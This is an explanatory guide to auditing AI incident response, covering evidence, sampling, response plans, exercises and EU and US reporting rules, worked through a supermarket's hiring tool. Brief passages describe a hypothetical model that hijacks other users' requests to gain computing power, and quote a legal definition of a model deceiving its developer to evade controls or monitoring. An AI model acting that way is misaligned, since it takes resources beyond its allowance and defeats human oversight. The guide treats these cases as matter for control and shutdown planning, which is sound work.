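An auditor should give a system record more weight than a document only if the people whose work it covers cannot edit it. A register that they can edit in a shared spreadsheet counts as a document. Buscemi and colleagues therefore include a check that logs are tamper-evident, meaning that any later change leaves a trace.

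The PCAOB notes that an auditor needs less evidence to fail a control than to pass it. The email of 3 March and the register entry of 12 March are enough to show one breach of the two-day rule, but it would take more than two records to show that recruiters usually follow it. A single breach doesn't make the control ineffective, since the PCAOB accepts that an effective control may sometimes fail.

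### Documents written for the audit

Sometimes an organisation writes a plan only because the auditor has asked for one. The file's properties may show this. If the supermarket's plan is dated January on its cover but the file was created in September, three days after the auditor's request, the auditor will want an explanation. Other signs are a "version 4" with no record of versions 1 to 3, twelve monthly reports all saved on the same afternoon, and a January plan that uses a job title the company introduced only in the summer. The strongest sign is usually an interview in which the person the plan puts in charge of suspending the tool first learns of that responsibility from the auditor.

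Each of these can have an innocent cause. Moving files to a new server can reset their creation dates, and a person may have taken over the role last week. The auditor therefore looks for independent evidence of the earlier date, such as an email with the plan attached or the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

Writing a missing document late is not misconduct in itself. Raji and colleagues expect auditors to find documentation scattered or absent, and allow them to either require the product team to write it retroactively or draft it themselves. If the supermarket's plan is correctly dated September, it can show that the supermarket has a plan now, but it isn't evidence about March. Dating it January would be misleading.

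The danger grows when a supplier produces both the documents and the audit. In 2026, anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports, in which accountants give an opinion on a service company's controls. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they claimed that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, that drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence, and that board minutes were invented. Delve denied the accusations and said that the materials were standard templates and that independent auditors gave the opinions, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

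Identical wording alone would be consistent with Delve's account, because many honest companies start from a template, but conclusions that predate the evidence would be much harder to explain. A very fast audit is also a warning sign. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* reports that firms often sign SOC reports within days or weeks, which leaves little time to trace anything.

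### How many records to sample

Suppose the software company receives several thousand fault reports a year, and its plan gives staff two working days to classify each one. The auditor can't check them all, so they draw some at random and compare the date each report arrived with the date staff classified it.

Let p be the share of reports that staff classified late. A report drawn at random is on time with probability 1 − p, and n reports are all on time with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that the register is large compared with the sample. The auditor picks a small probability a and solves

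(1 − p)^n = a, which gives p = 1 − a^(1/n).

Here p is the highest failure rate still consistent with a clean sample at confidence 1 − a. With 25 clean records and a = 0.10, p is 8.8%. If staff had classified 8.8% of the reports late, a sample of 25 would still contain no late classifications one time in ten.

| Records drawn, none failing | Highest failure rate at 90% confidence | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
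|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6% | 25.9% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 45 | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 59 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.0% |

To find the sample size for a chosen rate, the auditor rearranges the formula to n = ln a / ln(1 − p) and rounds the result up. A rate of 5% at 95% confidence gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 records.

Government auditors use similar sample sizes. GAO (2026), in its Financial Audit Manual for US federal agencies, tells auditors to draw 45 items if they expect no failures, at 90% confidence and a tolerable failure rate of 5%. They may accept one failure in 78 items, or two in 105. For testing compliance with laws and contracts, the minimum is 32 items at 80% confidence if the related controls seem effective, and 58 at 95% if they do not. The exact formula gives 59 in that last case, a negligible difference.

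GAO accepts 90% confidence in tests of controls because its auditors generally have other evidence about the same controls. An auditor who relies only on the register has less reason to accept that level. The formula also doesn't determine the tolerable rate. A rate of 5% may be acceptable for missing initials on invoices, but for reports of discrimination it would mean tolerating the neglect of as many as one in twenty.

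The arithmetic holds only under certain conditions:

- The auditor decides beforehand what counts as a failure. If nobody can find the record for a sampled item, and no other evidence will do, GAO counts that item as a failure too.
- The auditor makes the selection. Twenty-five "typical" entries from the head of recruitment prove nothing about the rest, and the European Commission's rules for platform audits forbid the audited company to interfere with the sample.
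- The records come from one process. If each store handles reports in its own way, GAO would have the auditor sample the stores separately, and 45 clean records from the whole chain would say very little about the store in question.
- The auditor doesn't keep drawing until the result improves. One failure in 45 raises the ceiling at 90% confidence from 5% to about 8.4%. GAO bars auditors from adding records at that point and reading the larger sample off the same table, because this gives the control a second chance that the calculation did not allow for.

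Small registers need a different calculation because each record drawn noticeably reduces the number left. If an auditor draws 25 entries from a register of 60 and finds no faults, the auditor can be 90% confident that at most four of the other 35 are faulty, or 6.7% of the register. With so few entries, though, the auditor may as well read them all.

### Incidents missing from the register

Even if every entry in the register passes the test, some incidents may never have been registered. The recruiter who emailed a colleague on 3 March and then forgot about it would have left no entry to sample. Auditors therefore also start from places where an incident would leave a trace whether or not anyone registered it, and look for the matching entry.

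The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) includes a version of this for secure development. Before taking a sample, the auditor obtains the company's list of AI models and compares it with the logs of training jobs and the systems that release models, in case the list omits any. The guidelines are less thorough on the security of programming interfaces, where the auditor checks only whether suitable measures exist and whether someone reviews them at least once a year and after significant changes.

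An incident register can omit many of the events it is meant to record, as a study of US hospitals found. For the HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, inspectors at the US health department took cases of harm they had identified in an earlier study and looked for them in the hospitals' own incident systems. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events, of which 49% were missing from their systems and another 16% had unclear answers. In many cases, staff had not regarded the event as harm or said that recording it was not standard practice, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. A 2012 report put the share of missing events at 86%, according to TechTarget.

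A sample of those hospitals' entries, however large, would not have uncovered this. The inspectors could also check whether the hospitals had reported captured events to outside bodies. In the HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, 15 of 94 captured events required such a report, and the hospitals had reported five.

For the hiring tool, the traces are applicants' complaints, alerts from the software, and overrides, where a recruiter rejects the tool's ranking and types in a reason. Suppose the register has 40 entries for the year, all made on time. The auditor reads all 90 complaints about recruitment and finds 20 that allege an unfair ranking, which the plan says must be registered. Seven of these are missing from the register, so the supermarket recorded 40 of at least 47 known cases.

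Recruiters also overrode the tool 1,200 times. Most overrides are ordinary disagreements, so the auditor draws 100 at random and reads the reasons. Four amount to a suspicion of bias, and none of the four is in the register. Across all 1,200 overrides, that suggests about 48 unregistered suspicions in the year, though the sample contains so few that the 90% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 107. Several may concern the same fault. Still, the register may hold fewer than half of the suspicions that recruiters put in writing.

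Tracing backwards works less well for hiring than for hospitals. An injured patient has a medical record, but a rejected applicant seldom learns how the tool ranked them and so has little reason to complain. If no recruiter noticed a problem either, the auditor has no complaint or override to start from.

### Repeating a step and confirming the facts

To find harm that nobody noticed, the auditor has to use the tool's own records to repeat a check that staff should have made. For the supermarket's monthly comparison of men and women in the top group, the auditor recalculates the shares from the May log and compares them with the May report. If the figures differ, perhaps because someone left out applicants who later withdrew, the report was wrong even though staff produced it on time. The auditor can also use the log and the CVs to compare applicants with and without career breaks, which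 the monthly check never covered. A large gap between the two groups would point to a weakness in the check's design.

Before issuing the report, the auditor shows the supermarket the facts behind each finding. GAO breaks a finding into the condition (what the auditor found), the criteria, the cause, the possible effect and a recommendation. For the late entry, the condition is the two dates and the criterion is the two-day rule. The supermarket may correct either, for instance by showing that the email of 3 March concerned a different tool, but it may not negotiate the conclusion.

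New evidence often arrives at this stage, and the auditor tests it like any other. Suppose the supermarket sends a note dated 13 March that records the head of recruitment's decision to leave the tool running. The file's history shows that the note was created the day after the draft findings went out, and no email or calendar entry from March mentions the decision. The auditor can report that the head of recruitment recalls making the decision, but keeps the finding that no record from the time supports this.

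## What auditors check in an incident response plan

The late register entry and the missing decision concern only two steps of the supermarket's plan. The rest of the plan must specify how staff stop the tool, what they save for the investigation, whom they tell, and who may switch the tool back on. It helps auditors to read the plan in the order staff would use it, because the later steps are of little use if nothing triggers the first.

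### Why a cybersecurity plan is not enough

A company that reuses its cyberattack plan for AI may miss harms that involve no attack. NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is a common model for such plans. Its 2025 revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), defines an incident as an event that endangers information or computer systems "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate a law or a security or usage policy. All seven of its examples involve an attacker. But the hiring tool can rank applicants with career breaks lower while running exactly as its makers built it. Without a break-in or a server failure, the security team may never open its plan.

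The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises organisations to plan for inaccurate and biased outputs as well as attacks. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also counts declining accuracy and algorithmic bias as incidents, but each of its six sample playbooks gives step-by-step instructions for responding to one kind of attack.

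A single fault in an AI system can also move thousands of applicants down a few places in a ranking without making any one file look alarming. A supplier often owns the model, so the company that sees the harm can't fix the cause. People may also depend on a system so heavily that switching it off harms them too.

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams made an early case for response plans at the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers, and described five kinds of restriction a developer could impose afterwards: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. The developer can enforce these only while it controls access to the model, so they don't work on outsiders who have their own copy.

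*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats these restrictions as one part of a wider set of overlapping safeguards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. It describes a field in which the most relevant work is less than a year old and the steps closely follow the previous edition of NIST's guide. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still calls for playbooks tested in operation, with separate versions for providers, deployers and regulators. Auditors of frontier developers can currently draw on several proposed frameworks, but there is no agreed standard.

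### What sets the plan in motion

A trigger should be something staff can notice without investigating, such as three similar complaints in a week or a monthly comparison outside its limits. Many weak plans start only after a "confirmed malfunction", but confirming a malfunction requires the investigation that the plan is supposed to start. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, asks company boards for documented thresholds so that staff don't overlook ambiguous failures.

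The plan should accept reports from recruiters and applicants, because automatic alerts are not enough on their own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Nelson and colleagues also want organisations to give outsiders a way to report incidents and to take those reports seriously.

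Auditors test the plan's trigger by checking whether its wording would have covered each complaint, alert and override from the previous year. This tests the plan's design. To check whether staff followed the plan, auditors match the same complaints to the incident register.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that an overly sensitive trigger can produce so many false alarms that staff start to assume every alert is false. They suggest a low threshold for mild steps, such as filtering a model's outputs, and a high threshold for shutting the model down.

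### How serious the incident is

The plan should define severity levels, name the person who assigns them, and set a time limit for doing so. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. They suggest weighing factors such as how critical the system is, how the incident affects services and data, who the attacker is, and how easily the organisation can recover. The fault in the hiring tool would score low on these factors because it has interrupted no service, leaked no data and involved no attacker.

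An AI plan therefore needs a measure of harm to people and a rule for adding it up. Without such a rule, twenty stores can each record a minor incident without anyone noticing that together they amount to a major one. Sidhu and colleagues consider how to count harm that one model spreads over many people an open problem, and they find no standard classification of AI incidents, so the supermarket has to write its own rule. It could treat all reports with the same suspected cause as one incident, count everyone the tool has ranked since the fault probably began, and assign the highest severity level if the count exceeds 500.

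The person who assigns the level should not have targets that depend on keeping the tool running. To check the ratings, the auditor removes the recorded level from a sample of past incidents, rates them again from the plan's definitions, and compares the results. If the original ratings are consistently lower, either the definitions are vague or someone had a reason to play the incidents down. The plan must also allow the level to rise. Nelson and colleagues distinguish "escalation", which brings in more people or time, from "elevation", which brings in more senior managers. A plan should state what prompts each.

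### Who acts, and who may stop the tool

Each task in the plan needs a named post, a deputy and contact details that work at night and at weekends. The auditor compares the names with the current staff list and holiday calendar, and may ring the emergency number. Plans often name someone who has left, or a deputy who always takes leave in the same week as the person they cover for.

The most important power a plan can grant is to suspend the system without asking anyone else. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate it with an invented case in which a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that a hack is under way, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The playbook allows the team's leader to shut the model down without further authorisation.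 The paper also cites Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop the line.

In CoSAI's sample table of roles, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and both consult the legal team. An auditor should ask whether the engineer may act before the lawyers reply. If not, the lawyers can block the decision, even though the table only gives them a consulting role.

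Auditors can check who has the power to suspend the tool by reading the written delegation and the tool's list of user permissions. A duty manager who has authority on paper still cannot suspend the ranking without a login that can disable it. Auditors can also ask what happened to the last person who stopped the tool. If their boss reprimanded them for a false alarm, colleagues will hesitate to stop it even when the plan allows them to.

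When a supplier owns the model, Nelson and colleagues say the contract should divide the responsibilities and state whether the supplier may act on the customer's behalf, for example by switching off a service. CoSAI published a separate framework on shared responsibility in May 2026. The supermarket can't alter the software company's model, but it can hide the rankings from its recruiters, so its plan should authorize someone to do that without contacting the supplier first.

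### Containing the fault without adding to the harm

Containment stops further harm while the cause is still unknown. For the hiring tool, the options are to return to an earlier version (rollback), to switch off one function, such as the score, while keeping the list of applications, or to have recruiters read all the applications themselves. The right choice depends on how the system works. CoSAI suggests disabling an AI agent's access to the other software it uses to carry out tasks, and isolating the suspect source when a model draws on a collection of documents.

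Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. If every version of the tool has treated career breaks as missing experience, restoring last month's version won't fix the problem. The auditor asks where the company keeps the earlier version, when someone last restored it, and how long that took.

Manual fallback tends to fail because there are too few people to do the work. If 3,000 applications arrive over two working days in December and each takes five minutes to read, the supermarket needs 250 hours of work, or about sixteen people doing nothing else. A plan that relies on manual review should include this calculation and show where those people will come from.

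Suspending an AI tool may only slow down hiring in a shop, but in a hospital or an emergency service it can lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on fallback systems with such customers in advance, to contact them first, and to keep the model available to an approved list of them where this is safe. They also want contracts that guarantee minimum uptime to include exceptions, because otherwise the contract creates pressure to restart a dangerous model. They worry that companies will be slower to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before either had reached that point.

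Containment measures should also have an end date. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours and a temporary one that may stay for two weeks. When auditors ask for a list of current workarounds, they sometimes find one still in place from the year before.

### Saving evidence and telling people

CoSAI recommends copying the logs, settings and model before containment begins. It also recommends keeping the raw outputs, because the same model can answer the same input differently the next time. The plan should state whether copying or containment comes first, because the system may keep harming people while staff make copies. Suspending the hiring tool deletes nothing, so the supermarket can suspend it first and copy afterwards. If containment means wiping a chatbot's memory, staff have to copy first.

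Routine deletion can also destroy the records needed to investigate an incident. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample finding in which a company's normal retention schedule erased conversations before anyone could investigate them. It proposes keeping flagged sessions for longer, for instance 90 days. An auditor can check for this by choosing one past incident and asking for every record of it, including the order that stopped the deletion. As Sidhu and colleagues recommend, the file should also cover what the organisation did, such as recent changes to the system and who approved them.

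The plan should state who notifies whom, about what, and by when. It should cover the other companies in the chain, the users, the people affected and, within legal deadlines, the authorities. Plans adapted from cybersecurity often omit the people affected because they are neither customers nor users. For example, a job applicant rejected by a supermarket has no account with the company that made the hiring tool, and may not know that the supermarket used it. The auditor can test whether staff could notify applicants by asking them to produce, on the spot, a list of everyone the tool ranked between two dates.

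A notice should also offer a remedy, such as a fresh review by a person while the vacancy is still open. The plan should stop the press office from denying the problem before anyone has looked into it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies real responses to AI incidents and includes a category for denial and defensive action, alongside access restrictions and investigations.

### Finding the cause, restarting and reviewing

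An investigation that ends with "human error" or "the model drifted" has usually stopped too early. Nelson and colleagues ask for the sequence of events and the systemic causes behind it. O'Brien and colleagues ask why the original risk assessment missed the problem. In the supermarket's case, the reason for the low rankings probably lies with the software company, so the auditor checks whether the contract gives the supermarket a right to see that company's findings.

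Many technology companies hold "blameless" reviews after incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that people close to an incident disclose more when they don't expect punishment. This approach can conflict with an audit, which has to establish who decided what. A good compromise is for the review to record each decision, when it was made and the post of the person who made it, and to leave discipline to a separate process.

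The plan should set the conditions for a restart in advance, because people are in a hurry after an incident. CoSAI recommends that the repaired system meet performance and fairness thresholds before full release, then return gradually under closer monitoring. For a frontier model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues set an "extremely high bar" for restarting, with outside testers involved if possible and permanent withdrawal as an alternative. The auditor checks the system's log to confirm that the restart came after both the test results and the approval.

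CoSAI calls for a post-incident review within one to two weeks of the incident's end, with an owner and a deadline for each action. Nelson and colleagues often favor sharing lessons sooner, since recovery from a cyberattack can now take weeks or months. The simplest way for an auditor to check whether the company recorded any lessons is to compare the versions of the plan from before and after a serious incident. If they are identical, the auditor asks whether the incident really gave the company no reason to change the plan.

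### Exercises

A company that has had no incidents has no record of using its plan. Exercises can supply one.

| Exercise | What staff do | What it can show | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an invented incident | Whether people know their roles, and where the plan has gaps | Scenario, attendance list, decisions, actions with owners |
| Technical rollback drill | Restore an earlier version in a test environment | Whether rollback works, and how long it takes | System logs with start and end times, test results |
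| Unannounced test | Respond to a planted report that they believe is real | Whether staff follow the plan on an ordinary day | Time of the planted report, register entry, messages, decision |

A tabletop exercise leaves the off switch untested, and a rollback drill doesn't show whether anyone would decide to use it. An unannounced test comes closest to providing evidence of operating effectiveness. For the hiring tool, this could be a complaint from an invented applicant. One senior manager should know about the test and end it before anyone suspends the real tool or writes to real applicants.

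CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletops with changing scenarios, and drills that measure response times. Nelson and colleagues include critical suppliers in exercises, which matters here because only the software company can restore an earlier model. The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) shows how to press tabletop participants for specific answers. If a participant answers "We would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where the organisation has recorded it. Afterwards the facilitator circulates a summary of decisions, risks and agreed actions, which an auditor can use to check whether anyone carried out the actions.

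The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a tabletop exercise in June 2024 with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Participants concluded that an attack on an AI system calls for a different playbook from a typical hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA was developing a playbook with industry for AI security incidents.

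*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members over two rounds. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The format tests how governments make decisions in a crisis, so it is weak evidence about any company's plan. Both this exercise and CISA's started from an attack, so a company that borrowed either scenario would not test its response to a fault that develops slowly and involves no attacker. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. The firm's classification of AI incidents includes discrimination and user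 error.

### How much access the auditor needs

Gomez and colleagues include incident response in an illustrative yearly audit plan for a frontier AI developer. They schedule it for the third quarter and allot it 80 days, compared with 100 days each for audits of dangerous-capability tests and safety filters. Their reasons are "high residual risk" and an "untested capability". They seek evidence at four levels of access:

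- Structural: the incident response policy and the response team's charter.
- Procedural: the response procedures and playbooks.
- Operational: incident logs, results of tabletop exercises, and interviews with the response team.
- Technical: the mechanisms for containment and rollback.

The paper doesn't show how it arrived at 80 days, and an audit of one hiring tool should take far less. The levels of access are more useful than the number. An auditor who sees only the policy and playbooks can judge the plan's design. They need logs and interviews to find out whether staff follow it, and technical access to learn whether the rollback would work. A company that refuses technical access for security reasons can let the auditor watch its engineers perform a rollback.

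### The supermarket's plan, marked up

The plan below is invented, and so are the auditor's comments. Comments with no criterion behind them are advice rather than findings.

1. *"This plan applies when a recruiter suspects that the ranking disadvantages a group of applicants."* Suspicion is enough, which is good. But the clause leaves out complaints from applicants, alerts from the software, and faults that affect everyone, such as lost CVs.

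2. *"The recruiter records the suspicion in the incident register within two working days."* An auditor can test this precisely, but two days is too long in the December rush. Change it to the same day.

3. *"The recruiter rates the incident as low, medium or high."* The plan defines none of the three, and a recruiter sees only one store. Give the rating to someone at head office who can combine reports.

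4. *"The head of recruitment decides whether to suspend the tool."* There is no deadline, no deputy and no duty to write the decision down, including a decision to leave the tool running. With such a duty, the March decision would have left a record, or its absence would have been a clear breach.

5. *"While the tool is off, recruiters read all applications themselves."* Nobody has estimated the hours. Add the calculation for the busiest week, and the option of hiding only the scores.

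6. *"The IT department keeps all relevant data."* Staff will disagree about what is relevant. List the rankings, original CVs, software version, settings and overrides, and require IT to stop automatic deletion on the day of the report.

7. *"The head of recruitment informs the software company."* Add a deadline, the authorities where the law requires it, and the applicants. Someone wrongly rejected on Monday could still get the job if they hear by Thursday.

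8. *"The software company finds and corrects the cause."* The supermarket's own plan can't bind its supplier, so the contract must contain this duty. The cause may also lie in the supermarket's settings, or in recruiters who open only the first ten applications.

9. *"The tool returns to use when the software company confirms that it works."* The company that made the repair also approves it. The supermarket should run its own test, with pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, and the head of recruitment should sign the result before the restart.

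10. *"The head of recruitment reviews this plan every January."* After an incident in February, the lessons could wait eleven months. Require a review within two weeks of each serious incident, and let someone else lead it, because the head of recruitment's own decision will be among the things under review.

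## What auditors check in incident records and reports to authorities

An incident at the supermarket should be recorded in the incident register, and the law may also require a report to an authority. The register entry and the report describe the same events, so an auditor can check one against the other. Much of this work involves calculating the time between key dates: when the harm began, when somebody noticed it, when the company knew enough to act, when it classified the incident, when it told the authority, and when it corrected the fault.

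### What the register has to hold

The AI Act doesn't require a register of incidents for high-risk systems and leaves the form of incident records to the provider. It comes closer to requiring one for the largest general-purpose models. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires their providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents.

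For a hiring tool, the auditor takes the required fields from the company's own policy, or works back from what an outside report would need. A usable entry contains:

- the date of each step, and the record that supports it
- what the tool did, described separately from any theory about the cause
- the software version and settings at the time
- who suffered harm, and how many people
- the severity level, who assigned it, and why
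- the decision to report or not to report, with the legal reasoning
- copies of whatever the company sent outside, with receipts
- the correction, and the evidence that it worked

A decision not to report an incident is the easiest to leave out of the records, because nothing happens afterwards to remind anyone of it. Without a record, an auditor can't tell whether the organisation considered reporting the incident and decided against it, or simply overlooked it.

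Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template whose fields also suit a register. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which is more honest than entering a guess as a precise date. The template has separate counts for affected users and affected non-users, such as rejected applicants. Sidhu and colleagues criticise the European Commission's template for focusing too narrowly on users.

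### Matching the register to what left the company

For every register entry that the company classed as reportable, the auditor asks for the report and the authority's receipt. They then collect what the company told outsiders, including reports to authorities, notices to customers, letters from lawyers and insurance claims, and look for matching entries in the register. If the software company warned its insurer in April about a possible discrimination claim, and the register records the same fault as "no harm", one of the two documents is wrong.

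Both the dates and the contents of reports to authorities have to match the incident records. For each report, the auditor uses messages and meeting notes from before it was sent to list what staff knew at the time, then marks what the report left out.

### When the EU requires a report

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

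- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined. The hiring tool would most likely fall under (c). More women than men take career breaks, so marking applicants down for these breaks may discriminate indirectly by sex. Someone with legal training has to make that judgement, and the auditor looks for a record of it.

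The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a disruption under (b), or for a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach of laws protecting individuals that reaches across several member states
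- 10 days for a death, with a duty to report as soon as the provider or deployer suspects the system caused it
- 15 days for everything else

A software company that sells the same faulty ranking to employers in several countries may have two days, rather than fifteen, to report the incident. An auditor should check whether anyone considered the shorter deadline when classifying the incident.

If the provider doesn't yet have all the facts, it may send an initial report and complete it later. After reporting, it must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. Hiding the scores from recruiters would leave the evidence intact, but retraining the model might destroy some of it.

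For medical devices, and for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires reports only of harm under (c). An auditor of a diagnostic tool would therefore look for injuries in the medical device reports and for discrimination in the AI Act reports. If the AI Office supervises a system, the provider reports to the Office instead of the national authority.

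### Draft guidance, and a duty with nothing to apply to yet

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced drafts of the guidance and a reporting template on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November. The Commission does not appear to have finalised either document by early December 2026. Auditors can use the drafts to understand how the Commission reads Article 73, but shouldn't base a finding on them alone.

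Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an indirect causal link between an AI system and a harm is enough to require a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission's examples include a discriminatory AI selection procedure that puts qualified applicants at a disadvantage and a wrong medical analysis that does harm only after a clinician acts on it. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting by pointing out that a person made the final decision. The law firm Hunton says the draft also counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible incidents or malfunctions, although each still has to lead to one of the four harms.

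In practice, the reporting duty in Article 73 begins only when the Act's postponed high-risk rules take effect, which for the hiring tool means December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines "high-risk" is in the postponed part.

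Until then, failing to report an incident does not breach Article 73. The exemption for tools already on the market also applies to Article 73, so some hiring tools will have no reporting duty even in 2028.

### Rebuilding a timeline

Suppose Article 73 already applied to the software company, and an auditor has gathered the following dates for the fault with career breaks, each from a different record.

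| Step | Date | Record | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | 2 February | Tool's log: a new version starts, and applicants with career breaks drop | – |
| Detection | 3 March | Recruiter's email to a colleague | 29 |
| Supermarket registers the incident | 12 March | Incident register | 9 |
| Software company becomes aware | 16 March | Supermarket's message in the support inbox | 4 |
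| Classification | 24 March | Signed note: probable breach of equality law | 8 |
| Report | 30 March | Authority's receipt | 6 |
| Correction | 9 April | Tool's log: corrected version starts | 10 |

Whether the report met the 15-day limit depends on whose awareness counts, which the words "where applicable" don't make clear. If the 15 days run from when the software company became aware, the limit expired on 31 March and the report arrived a day early. If they run from the supermarket's register entry, the report was three days late, and if they run from the recruiter's email, it was twelve days late. It's also arguable whether one recruiter's suspicion makes a whole company aware of a breach of equality law. The auditor should show all three calculations and say which one the finding relies on.

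The article requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a probable breach, with day 15 as the outer limit. The software company had a signed note recording a probable breach by 24 March, so it should have reported then. It waited six more days, and it needs to explain that delay even if the outer limit had not expired. Article 26 also requires a deployer to inform the provider immediately once it has identified a serious incident, but the supermarket messaged the software company thirteen days after the recruiter's email.

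The auditor also looks for changes to the tool between 16 and 30 March. If engineers retrained the ranking on 26 March to see whether that fixed the problem, they may have altered the evidence four days before the authority learned of the problem. A saved copy of the old version would be a good response to that finding.

The longest interval in the table is the 29 days before anyone noticed, and no reporting deadline applies to it. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to set a target for the average time to detection and review it regularly. An average can hide one very slow case among many quick ones, so an auditor should also ask for the longest time. The average also excludes incidents that nobody has detected yet.

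Timelines built from official forms can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission asks for an incident's start, detection and end without formally defining them. The "end" could be the day the company repaired the tool or the day the harm stopped. Those dates are far apart for the hiring tool, because an applicant wrongly rejected in February still doesn't have the job on 9 April.

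### Deadlines for frontier and general-purpose models

Duties to report incidents with general-purpose AI are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted them. Several US states have since followed with laws for frontier developers.

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers the report | Time limit |
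|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice adds limits of 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident, as California defines it | 72 hours |
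| Illinois | Frontier developers | Safety incident under the state's law | 72 hours |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days as Article 73 and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Article 55 duty took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office has had powers to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission has a separate template for these reports and says that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing, so providers have one less reason to delay.

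A company can rarely finish an investigation within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, so its first report will usually have little detail. Auditors there should spend more time on the follow-up reports and check whether the company corrected early statements that turned out to be wrong. A company subject to several of these laws is best off working to the shortest deadline.

Security law can require another report about the same incident. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If a company sends two authorities different accounts of one incident, the auditor asks it to explain the differences.

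California defines a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly than the name suggests, limiting it to four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

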